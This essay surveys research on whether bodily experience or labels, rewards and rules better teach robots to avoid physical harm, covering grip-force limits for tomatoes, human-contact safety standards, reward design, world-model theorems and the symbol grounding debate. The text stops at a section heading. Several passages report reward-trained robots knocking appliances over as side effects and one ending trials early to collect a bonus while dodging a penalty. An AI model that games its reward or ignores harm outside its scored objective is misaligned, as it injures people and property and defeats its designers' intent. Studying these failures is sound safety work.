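# Does bodily experience make agents better at avoiding physical harm than labels and rewards do?

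## What is being compared: being told about harm and experiencing it

Artificial agents that act in the physical world, such as warehouse arms and household robots, can break things and injure people. Designers have two broad ways to teach them to avoid this. They can tell the agent which actions are harmful by labelling examples, giving numerical scores or writing rules. Or they can let the agent act through a body, sense the effects of its actions and perhaps take damage itself, which is roughly how animals and small children learn. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and cognitive science disagree about how much bodily experience adds to instruction. The answer matters to designers because touch sensors cost money, real trials break things, and they need a reason to make a robot easy to damage.

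### A tomato and a child's hand

Suppose a robot hand has to pick a ripe tomato out of a crate, and later the same hand has to take hold of a child's. With the tomato it can fail in two directions. Han (2026), in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects*, writes the task as a pair of limits on the grip force $F$:

$$\frac{mg}{\mu} < F < F_{\max}$$

The object slips if the grip force is below the lower limit, which depends on the object's weight $mg$ and the friction coefficient $\mu$. It is crushed if the force exceeds $F_{\max}$. Neither limit is known before the hand touches the object.

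Tomatoes are hard to grip without damage because their stiffness varies so much. *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* (Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas, 2026) reports that the stiffness of a whole tomato falls from about 10,000 newtons per metre when firm to about 2,000 when overripe. Damage depends on strain, the compression as a share of the fruit's size, which is $F/(kD)$ for a grip force $F$ on a fruit of stiffness $k$ and diameter $D$. The paper's simulations set the damage threshold at 1.5 per cent strain, between the point where tomato cells deform (0.5 to 1 per cent) and visible bruising (3 per cent). A tomato five centimetres across reaches that threshold at 7.5 newtons if it is firm and 1.5 newtons if it is overripe. It weighs about 65 grams, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5 the hand needs about 1.3 newtons to hold it, which is only about 0.2 newtons below the overripe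 fruit's threshold.

If a person watches the hand and marks one grasp "bad", that one-bit label doesn't show whether the hand squeezed too hard, dropped the tomato or scratched it on the crate.

A reward of minus one carries little more information than a label. It arrives at a particular step, which helps show when the mistake happened, and an algorithm can add it to other numbers. But if a designer gives minus one both for bruising an object and for dropping it, the agent receives the same signal whether it needs to loosen its grip or tighten it. Using different numbers would distinguish the two mistakes, and an agent that varied its grip over many attempts might work out the pattern even without them.

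A written rule can specify direction and quantity and still be the wrong rule. In simulations by Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas, a gripper with a fixed force limit of 5 newtons carried 94 per cent of objects but damaged 65 per cent. Stopping at the first detectable contact reduced damage to 4 per cent, but only 69 per cent of objects were carried. A rule that capped strain at 1.25 per cent did far better, with 92 per cent carried and 0.3 per cent damaged. An operator still types in that cap, but applying it requires the stiffness of each fruit, which the gripper can measure only by pressing. The controller therefore starts by assuming that the fruit is as soft as the softest in the crop, presses as far as that fruit could bear, revises its estimate and presses a little further. Fruit softer than the assumed minimum is damaged on the first press. On real cherry tomatoes, the method reduced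 the number of grasps that left marks from eight in ten to one in ten. On medium tomatoes it made no difference, with three grasps in six leaving marks either way.

A force trace is the record of force against jaw position that such a gripper collects many times a second. Its slope gives the object's stiffness. *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?* (Beveridge and Nayar, 2026) combines the trace with a camera-based touch sensor. The robot estimated elasticity from how the contact patch grew as the fingers closed, and weight and friction from shear and slip in the first moments of the lift. Vision had given only the object's class, such as "pepper", and the range of values for that class. Touch narrowed that range for the particular pepper being held, and the robot used less than half the excess force of grippers that did not adapt.

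Yet a force trace alone doesn't show that 3 per cent strain is worse than 1 per cent. People decide how much strain is too much, and they set different limits. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) accepts cherry tomatoes squeezed by almost 23 per cent of their width if they show no visible damage. By that standard, the workable range for the tomatoes is 0.5 to 7 newtons, while the range for a chip is only 0.9 to 1.8 newtons.

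With the child's hand the balance shifts, because no one may look for the upper limit by squeezing until something gives. A label or a penalty comes after the injury. The force trace holds newtons at the fingertip and nothing about how much they hurt. Here the written rule carries most of the load. The international specification ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people, sets maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits partly to a German project that measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. The 2025 revision of the main industrial standard took them over unchanged. To turn a force limit into something a robot arm can obey, the specification treats flesh as a spring of stiffness $k$ and a collision as a meeting of two masses,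 the robot's $m_R$ and the body part's $m_H$. The highest permissible speed at impact is then

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

so a heavier arm has to move more slowly. For slow, sustained contact, which is what holding a hand amounts to, the force limits are at most half those for a brief knock.

It is unclear how well these numbers fit a child, because neither the German trial nor *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a trial on 40 men, included children. In the trial on 40 men, the average force at pain onset ranged from 23.7 to 106.9 newtons depending on the body part, with a spread at both ends of well over half the average. One also cannot simply treat a child as a scaled-down adult. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobile robot into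 crash dummies at 3.1 metres per second. The child-sized dummy faced up to a 50 per cent risk of serious chest injury, while the adult dummy's main risk was a broken shin, at 33 per cent. Those were whole-body collisions, so they give no figure for a hand.

### The terms

Physical harm is damage to an object, an animal, a person or the agent's own body that the agent causes by acting or by failing to act. Examples include a bruised tomato and a child injured in a fall because the robot let go. Pain without damage does not count, although safety limits use the onset of pain as a cautious proxy for damage.

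Symbolic feedback is a label, number, rule or warning about how good or bad an action is, without the physical event itself. Embodied experience is the data an agent gets by acting through a body and sensing the result. It has three parts, and an agent can have any of them without the rest:

- Contact sensing is the measurement of force, pressure, slip, temperature or joint load while the body touches something.
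- Own action means that the agent chooses the movement whose result it observes, instead of watching somebody else's.
- Own stakes means that what happens can damage the agent's body or reduce its later ability to act.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a single number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to raise the total reward over time. The policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. A designer normally writes the formula for the reward. Han notes that designers often control grip force by adding terms to this formula until the grip is right.

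A world model is a learned predictor that takes the present state and a candidate action and estimates what the agent will observe next. An agent with a world model can compare grips before it tries any. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the tomato in the bowl" and outputs robot movements. Its builders usually start with a network already trained on web images and text, then train it further on robot data. *Embodied Language Learning*, a survey by Amin and Rayz (2024), reports that in one early example, RT-2 from 2023, this mixture of data still did not get the robot to produce new kinds of motion.

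### The symbol grounding problem

An older argument from cognitive science underlies much of the debate. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself, rather than just to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. A machine that knows "bruise" only through other words, such as "pressure", "skin" and "damage", would be in the same position.

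Grounding is the link between an internal symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. Harnad proposed building this link up from the senses. A learner first forms analogue copies of what reaches its sensors. It then uses feedback on the right names to pick out the features that mark a category, and attaches the name to those features. Grounded names can then be combined, so someone who recognises horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes".

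Harnad's zebra example supports both sides. His scheme requires sensory contact with some things, which counts against learning from text alone, but after that contact a learner can learn a great deal through words. The learner doesn't have to risk bodily harm. Harnad also left motor skill out of his account, though he expected it to matter as much as perception. In a footnote, he restricted the problem to models of the mind. If a machine performs well with ungrounded symbols, an engineer has no reason to demand more, though Harnad suspected that grounding would improve robotics and machine vision.

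### Cases in between

Few real systems sit at either end.

| System | Contact sensing | Own action | Own stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot trained on reward | Only if the simulator computes contact forces and passes them on | Yes, in simulation | Slight: a fall may end the attempt, but a reset undoes it |
| Model trained on another robot's touch recordings | Yes, second-hand | No | No |
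| Language model that has read injury reports | No, only descriptions | No | No |
| Robot whose reward comes from its force sensor | Yes, though the reward keeps only one number of it | Yes | Only if excess force wears or breaks the hand |
| Beveridge and Nayar's grasping model | Simulated in training, real in use | Not in training; in use it sets the grip force | No |

The robot with the force-based reward shows that reward and experience can't be neatly separated. Its sensor readings are embodied experience when the agent receives the trace itself, and symbolic feedback once a formula has reduced them to a score. Stakes also come in degrees. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) count an agent as embodied to the extent that the world can alter its sensors, policy or actuators, and they grant that even ordinary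 simulated learners formally qualify.

Designers can also combine bodily data with very simple feedback, such as yes-or-no votes. For *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017) streamed simulated robots with ten body shapes for a month while viewers typed commands and voted yes or no on what the robots did. They then trained a predictor for each shape to guess the votes from the robot's own movements. The predictors for two of the shapes had lower errors than the others, so the body affected how much a learner could learn from yes-or-no feedback.

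### The case for experience

The argument that experience makes agents safer has six premises.

1. Avoiding harm requires predicting what an action does. The hand must tell a safe grip from a crushing one before it closes.
2. Symbolic feedback carries too little to learn this from. The same minus one can follow a drop and a bruise, and a rule about strain is useless to a gripper that cannot find the stiffness.
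3. Acting and sensing supply what is missing. Amin and Rayz argue that weight, hardness and deformability show themselves only when a learner handles things: lifting an opaque container is how one discovers that it is empty. Trying different actions also exposes cause and effect.
4. Own stakes make the agent heed what it has learned. Christov-Moore and colleagues hold that an agent which can break down for good has to keep itself going, and that consequences therefore matter to it without a designer's attaching a value to each one.
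5. The lesson extends to other bodies. On their account, an agent whose future depends on others gains from protecting what those others can do, and may come to treat them as part of what it maintains.
6. It extends to rare and severe harm. An agent that has to stay viable in a changing world learns causes instead of fixed responses, and knowledge of causes should carry over to events the agent has never met.

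Experience therefore makes physical behaviour more reliable. "Reliable" must mean that harm stays rare when the objects, people and places change, and that the robot still does its job. The second condition is needed because, as Zanella and colleagues remark, a robot that stays switched off trivially meets the standards.

Someone can accept part of this argument without accepting the rest. They may think an agent can learn things from touch that it can't learn from labels, but see no reason to give a robot a vulnerable body. Or they may think vulnerability makes an agent cautious about harm to itself, but doubt that this caution extends to others.

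### The case against

Opponents agree that a safe robot depends on a lot of knowledge about physics, but they deny that the robot has to learn it through its own body. An arm that keeps under the speed cap in ISO/TS 15066 stays below a pain threshold without predicting anything about the person in front of it, because engineers made the predictions beforehand. Although one label is a single bit, other symbolic feedback can carry much more information. A force limit summarizes tests on a hundred people. Text records what has happened to far more bodies than any robot will touch, and a system with some grounding could use it as Harnad's novice uses the description of a zebra.

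On this view, touch is a sensor that can be installed, and a robot can learn to use it from something other than its own experience. Beveridge and Nayar measured 270 fruits and vegetables, simulated 200,000 grasps from the measurements and trained their model on those grasps. The minimum grip force needed in simulation correlated with the real minimum at 0.94. The finished robot has touch sensors in its fingers, but it did not have to damage real peppers to learn what the readings imply.

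A sceptic would say that an agent doesn't need stakes of its own, because training on reward already shapes its behaviour around the reward. Giving it a body to protect adds a second goal, and a robot that protects its own hand may let go of a child it is holding. The sceptic also sees little reason to expect that learning from damage to itself would teach a robot what hurts people. A metal gripper can withstand forces that would break a finger, and the same collision injures an adult and a child in different places. Nobody will let a robot crush people's fingers to learn about severe harm, but a rule can forbid it from doing so before it touches anyone.

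The comparison also depends on who decides what counts as harm. Mahoor and colleagues describe a household robot that breaks through a jammed door to fetch a book, so its owners add a penalty for breaking doors. When they later send it for life-saving medicine behind another jammed door, it returns without it. Mahoor and colleagues use the example to argue against fixed penalties. Someone could also use it to argue for learning from experience, but a force sensor would register much the same splintering in both cases, so it couldn't show that only the medicine justified breaking a door. Mahoor and colleagues' remedy was to collect more votes from people.

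## What labels and rewards can teach about consequences

The second premise of the argument for bodily experience is that symbolic feedback carries too little information for an agent to learn what its actions do. Whether this is true depends on how many trials the agent gets, what else it observes and how much damage it is allowed to cause while learning. A small calculation shows how these three factors trade off.

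### A fruit that breaks at an unknown force

Suppose that every fruit in a crate breaks at the same grip force, somewhere between 0 and 32 newtons, and a robot has to find that force to within 1 newton. Its only feedback after each squeeze is the word "broke" or "intact". The threshold could be in any of 32 one-newton intervals. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining intervals, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than $\log_2 32 = 5$ squeezes. The robot can always finish in five by halving the range each time. It tries 16 newtons, then 8 if the fruit broke or 24 if it survived, and so on. If the threshold is below 1 newton, all five squeezes break a fruit.

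A more careful robot can save fruit by making more attempts. If it starts at 1 newton and goes up in steps of 1, it breaks at most one fruit but may need 31 squeezes. In general, a robot that makes $t$ squeezes and may break at most $b$ fruits can tell apart

$$\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{t}{i}$$

intervals, so with two fruits to spare it needs eight squeezes. One-bit labels are therefore enough to learn the threshold. They are just slow or destructive.

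Real fruit is harder for the robot because, as with the tomatoes, the threshold varies from fruit to fruit. A label describes a fruit the robot has already squeezed and is only a rough guide to the next one.

A robot with a force sensor can measure a fruit's stiffness with one gentle squeeze, without breaking it. If 2 newtons compress the fruit by 1 millimetre, its stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre. To calculate the breaking force, the robot also needs to know the strain at which this type of fruit breaks. As with the tomatoes, the breaking force is that strain times the stiffness times the diameter. If the fruit is 5 centimetres across and breaks at 10 per cent strain, the breaking force is 10 newtons. Somebody had to break fruit to measure the 10 per cent and to check that it holds for both firm and soft fruit.

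The trace does make each label more useful. If the robot runs the same halving search over strain instead of force, it may again break five fruits, but it can then apply the resulting limit to the whole crop after squeezing each fruit gently once. The robot uses the trace to measure how each fruit differs and the labels to learn the strain at which damage begins.

### What a single number leaves out

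A reward must combine everything a designer cares about into one number. For a gripper that should work fast without bruising fruit, designers usually score each aim, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Badly chosen weights can give a drop and a bruise the same value. Better weights would fix that, but Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some trade-offs can't be achieved with any choice of weights.

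Suppose a firm grip scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, a soft grip scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and a medium grip scores 4 on both. If speed has weight $w$ and care has weight $1-w$, the firm grip earns $10w$ and the soft grip earns $10(1-w)$, and one of these is always at least 5. The medium grip earns 4 for every value of $w$, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum never uses it, even though an owner who didn't want to neglect either aim would choose it. Alternating between firm and soft grips would average 5 on both scores, but that average wouldn't help a customer whose crate was gripped firmly.

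A single reward number also cannot represent strict priorities among quantities that vary continuously. For example, a designer may want the robot to compare actions by how much fruit they move only when the actions are equally safe for people. Vamplew and colleagues therefore recommend a vector of rewards, with a separate entry for each aim, so that the agent can learn about all of them regardless of their current weights. The household robot that Mahoor and colleagues describe, which left life-saving medicine behind a jammed door, would then need new weights but no retraining, though someone would still have to tell it that the weights had changed.

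Vamplew and colleagues don't support premise 2, though. They agree that an agent can acquire knowledge by maximising a single number and object only to what happens when aims conflict.

Even when a reward measures only damage, the agent still has to work out what caused it. A robot may issue hundreds of motor commands between reaching for a fruit and putting it down, and learn only at the end that the fruit is bruised. The bruise could have come from the grip, the landing or a knock against the crate. Learning algorithms estimate which actions were responsible by comparing many attempts, but this works only if the possible causes vary separately. If a robot always grips ripe fruit hard and unripe fruit gently, its rewards fit "hard grips cause bruises" and "ripe fruit bruises" equally well. It has to grip some ripe fruit gently to find out which is true.

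### Harm that costs nothing

An agent trained by reward has no incentive to avoid damage that the reward doesn't cover. Such omissions are easy to overlook in a simulator, where breaking things costs no money. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to pick up an object and carry it to another place in the room. The robot received depth images and the position of its goal, and the reward covered only the delivery. After 45 million simulation steps, it succeeded in 82.7 per cent of trials with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, but succeeded without moving anything else in only 35.5 per cent. In one example, a robot pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter before delivering a silver pot to the dining table.

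The obvious repair is to put a price on the disturbance. Ni and colleagues added a term to the reward at each step:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the original reward, $d_t$ is the total distance of all the other objects from their starting positions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving them. The agent loses reward when it pushes a chair out of place and regains it when it puts the chair back.

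The robot did worse by both measures when it trained on this reward from the start, succeeding in 18.0 per cent of trials and succeeding without disturbance in 10.5 per cent. In the runs that failed outright, it typically picked up the target, collected the bonus for doing so and ended the trial a few steps later, before it could bump into anything. Ni and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged exploration before the robot had learned the task. When they introduced the penalty only after it had learned the task, with the same total of 45 million training steps, success rose to 80.1 per cent and success without disturbance to 46.5 per cent. In about 5 per cent of trials, the robot moved something out of its way and then put it back.

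So a reward can teach a robot to avoid side effects once someone has thought to penalize them. It didn't teach this robot very well, since in a third of all trials the robot still made the delivery but left something else out of place. The penalty also depended only on how far objects moved, in metres, so a cup that cracked without moving would incur no penalty.

### A budget for harm

To choose $\lambda$, a designer has to decide how much task reward a displaced chair is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces this exchange rate with a budget. The agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a separate cost $c_t$ at each step, and it has to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

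$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le B$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight and $B$ is the budget. A common method subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, as before, but adjusts $\lambda$ during training. It raises the price while the agent overspends and lowers it while the agent stays within budget.

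Ni and colleagues tried an algorithm of this type, PPO-Lagrangian, on the same task. With a starting penalty weight of 1, the robot succeeded in 30.8 per cent of trials and succeeded without disturbance in 15.2 per cent. With a starting weight of 15, it never succeeded. Other algorithms may be less sensitive to the starting weight, but some weaknesses come from the formulation itself.

Somebody still has to define the cost, so any harm missing from $c_t$ goes unpenalized, as before. The constraint also limits only the average cost. If each injury adds 1 to the cost and the budget is 0.01 per run, a robot that injures someone in one run out of a hundred complies (ignoring the discount). A broken arm counts the same as a pinched finger unless the designer scored them differently. An agent that learns about costs by incurring them may also go far over budget during training. Researchers now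 train vision-language-action models under such constraints, and some designers compute penalties from a pain-like signal in the robot's own body, but in both cases people choose what the cost or penalty measures.

### The case that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, would reject premise 2. They hypothesise that intelligence and the abilities that go with it, including perception and knowledge, can all arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. One of their examples is a kitchen robot whose only reward is a measure of cleanliness, which a person might judge by occasional inspection. To keep the kitchen clean, the robot would have to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, understand how utensils behave, handle them and remember where they are. Nobody needs to reward these abilities separately, because the robot can't clean well without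 them. Silver and colleagues expect touch to arise in the same way, and give the example of taking a sharp object out of a pocket.

Their argument exposes a weak point in premise 2, because agents trained on reward don't learn from the reward alone. In the standard formal set-up, the agent receives an observation at every step. The reward is one special part of what it receives, and the rest can include a force trace. The agent can learn from the trace how fruit behaves, and use that knowledge to get more reward.

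But Silver and colleagues offer little support for the view that instruction can replace experience, because they propose that the agent learn by trial and error, choosing actions and observing what follows. They count the agent's body, if it has one, as part of the environment. They deny that the agent needs any objective besides the reward, which bears more on premise 4, about stakes, than on premise 2.

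The main evidence for learning from rewards comes from board games. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then plus or minus 1. From this it found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, so one number at the end of a long game was enough to teach fine judgement. However, AlphaZero could lose as many games as it liked, while a robot that learns to handle fruit this way damages fruit as it learns. Winning is also all that counts in Go, whereas a reward for keeping a kitchen clean covers only part of what people want. It gives a robot reason to avoid smashing plates, because shards make a mess, but no reason to avoid hairline cracks, because a cracked plate is just as clean.

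### What a competent agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something narrower than Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. If an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, its policy contains a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. An outsider can recover the model by giving the agent different goals and observing what it does.

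The method works roughly by having the agent choose between two goals. Suppose that a squeeze at 10 newtons breaks a fruit with unknown probability $p$. One goal is to press a left-hand button and then break at most $k$ fruits in $n$ squeezes. The other is to press a right-hand button and then break more than $k$. The agent can't influence how many break, so a competent agent presses the button paired with the more likely outcome. As the outsider repeats the question with larger values of $k$, the agent switches from right to left near $k = pn$, so the outsider can estimate $p$ from the switching point. Doing this for every state and action recovers the whole transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

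The proof rests on several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time. The agent observes the state completely and follows a deterministic policy. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Finally, for every goal built from up to $n$ successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If a transition has true probability $p$, the value that the outsider recovers then differs from $p$ by at most

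$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is reasonable when a robot is handling a crate with spare fruit, since it can discard a damaged piece and pick up the next. The assumption fails if the robot breaks a unique vase or injures a person, because no action can restore the state before the accident.

The bound is also weak for rare events. For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 subgoals with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for a squeeze that breaks half of all fruits, and about 1.5 percentage points for a squeeze that breaks one fruit in a hundred. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so the guarantee allows a model in which that squeeze never breaks anything. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents need not learn such rare transitions. They also prove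 that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

In an experiment, agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The extraction still worked when the agents did well on average, and the mean error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

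For harm, much depends on whether the theorem covers variables that no goal mentions. Richens and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that goals can refer to any part of the state and that the agent is good at all of them. If the state includes a toaster's position, some of the goals are about the toaster. The robot that Ni and colleagues trained had goals about one object at a time and none about keeping the toaster where it was. It doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it learned how its elbow affects the toaster. *World model* is also a loose term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

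Some damage isn't visible to the agent, such as a bruise under a fruit's skin. Richens and colleagues left hidden variables as an open problem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The goals in his proof still refer to the true state, so the result seems to cover hidden bruises only when the agent's goals are about the bruises themselves. To choose well between two such goals, an agent must know how likely bruises are, even if it never finds out whether it achieved the goal it chose. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This applies to a robot whose goals concern only what its camera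 shows.

Richens and colleagues also distinguish between handling new goals and handling new surroundings. When two variables change together, an agent can be optimal at every goal in one environment without knowing which variable causes the other, but it needs to know this to cope with a changed environment. A reliable robot has to keep harm rare when the objects and places around it change, so it needs more than the theorem guarantees.

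The theorem gives good support to premise 1, that avoiding harm requires prediction, at least for agents with many different goals. It doesn't settle premise 2, because it concerns what a competent agent contains, not the data that made it competent. The agents in the experiment learned from recorded sequences of states and actions rather than from scores.

### Fewer labels with learned dynamics

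If an agent can learn from observation what its actions do, labels need only supply what counts as good or bad. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested roughly this division of labour in simulation. In preference-based learning, a teacher compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A network $\hat r$ then assigns a reward to each step, and training adjusts it until the preferred clips tend to have the higher totals:

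$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This formula uses only the totals. If a robot squeezes a fruit too hard and then drops it, the clip should get a low total, but one comparison doesn't determine how much of the loss is due to the squeeze and how much to the drop.

Metcalf and colleagues gave the reward network a second task: predicting a compressed description of the next state from the present state and action. This task needs no labels and can use every step the agent has taken. A simple final layer then computes the reward from what the network has learned about the dynamics. The table compares their method with PEBBLE, the earlier method it builds on. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The middle column gives the better of two variants.

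| Task | PEBBLE, few labels | Metcalf and colleagues, same labels | PEBBLE, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 (50 labels) | 0.66 | 0.74 (500 labels) |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 (50) | 0.65 | 0.56 (500) |
| Running | 0.35 (50) | 0.70 | 0.86 (500) |
| Pressing a button | 0.37 (2,500) | 0.49 | 0.66 (10,000) |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 0.15 (2,500) | 0.21 | 0.28 (10,000) |

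Metcalf and colleagues say that on walking and running tasks, their method matched with 50 labels the performance that existing approaches reached with 500. The match is only rough, since their method did better on the four-legged task and somewhat worse on the other two, and scores typically varied by around 0.2 between runs. On the two tasks that involve handling objects, which are closest to gripping fruit, the agent still needed thousands of labels and gained less from the dynamics. One variant failed on both. The labels came from programs with access to the true reward, and none concerned damage.

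Even so, the walking and running results fit the fruit example well, since in both, an agent that already knows what its actions do needs fewer labels. The agent learned this by acting and observing, so experience reduced the number of labels it needed, but that experience didn't require a sense of touch or a body that could break.

### Reward models that judge from video

Writing a reward formula for every household task would take too much work, so robotics researchers have begun to use general reward models. These are networks that take a video of a robot and its instruction as input and output a score at each moment. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested whether three such models detect the things that people mind. ReWind is trained on recordings of successful robots and on altered versions that stand in for failures. GVL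 uses a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score the frames. Dopamine is a vision-language model with extra training in estimating how far a task has progressed.

The test used 723 tasks from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run different robot policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Each task had two to six attempts. For pairs of attempts that the evaluator had scored differently, Tian and colleagues measured how often a model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator, with 0.5 being the result expected from guessing.

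On picking up and placing objects, the three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77. They fell to the low or middle 0.6s on turning objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 on using tools. In a recording from Tian and colleagues' own laboratory, for example, a robot was instructed to lift a lid with both hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising the robot's score. A robot trained on those scores would not learn from them to avoid the bowl.

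Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist almost entirely of successes because laboratories tend to discard their failures. To test this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of what could go wrong made little difference. Descriptions paired with video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed an example of how the reward should fall at each moment of a failed attempt, which brought an improvement of about 10 per cent. The samples were small, with 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool tasks, and newer models may judge better than GPT-5 did. But the weak effect of the written descriptions favours premise 2, because the model couldn't reliably apply a written warning to what was on the screen.

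A supporter of contact sensing might attribute the three models' mistakes to their lack of force or touch data. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge the same behaviour accurately without such data. This shows that the knock against the bowl was visible, but not that touch is irrelevant to seeing it. The human evaluators had handled bowls all their lives and could draw on that experience when they watched one being hit. Their scores were also the standard for the test, so if a robot cracked a bowl and the evaluator didn't notice, a model that rated the robot highly would have counted as correct.

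## What models trained on text and images know about physical danger

A description can carry far more information than a label. Unlike the word "bad", the sentence "it split because the fingers closed too far" gives the cause and shows which way to correct. Language models train on vast numbers of such descriptions, including accident reports, first-aid advice and engineering data, but they have never dropped or burned anything. If symbolic feedback carries too little information to teach an agent what actions do, as premise 2 holds, these models should be poor judges of physical danger.

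### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that text isn't enough in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

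Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus can only reply with vague praise, because it doesn't know what ropes and coconuts are. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them, but the octopus can't help.

The argument behind the story starts from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a set of pairs, $M \subseteq E \times I$, where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. Intents concern something outside language, such as a bear. To understand an expression is to find the intent paired with it. A model trained only on text is given expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller argue that no pattern within $E$ reveals how the two sets pair up, so more text would not help.

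The argument depends mostly on that last step, which the octopus example makes look stronger than it is. The octopus has overheard only two people chatting. If the cable had also carried a library of survival manuals, the octopus could have predicted a sensible reply about bears and sticks, and A could have used the advice whether or not the octopus understood it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did no better than the octopus when Bender and Koller sent it the plea for help, but later models handle such questions well. A robot's owner mostly needs the answers to be right, and Harnad conceded something close to this when he restricted the symbol grounding problem to models of the mind.

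Bender and Koller also limit their claim to models that learn from text alone. They accept that pictures or other data tied to the world could supply some of what text lacks. Most leading models now train on images as well, so the claim only partly applies to them.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think, for instance about mathematics. If he is right, a language model's lack of a body doesn't by itself show that it can't think or understand. It would still be unclear how much a being without senses could learn about physical objects.

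Text may convey how objects compare physically, even to a reader who has never touched them. If many texts mention that eggs break more easily than tomatoes, and tomatoes more easily than apples, such a reader can rank the three by fragility. The ranking alone doesn't give a grip force, because it would be the same if every breaking force were ten times higher. But texts also contain numbers, such as published measurements of tomato stiffness, and a few of these are enough to set the scale. A robot would still have to measure the particular tomato it was holding.

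Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply to the octopus more directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also from 2023. Vectors are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent words. They argue that a vector refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training has kept it for that reason. This can happen, they argue, when people judge a model's answers and training favours the answers they approve. They think learning to predict text may also be enough in some narrow areas. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. The process they mainly rely on, human approval, is symbolic feedback, so if they are right, premise 2 is wrong at least about reference, though it could still be right about forces.

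### Where the models' ratings differ from people's

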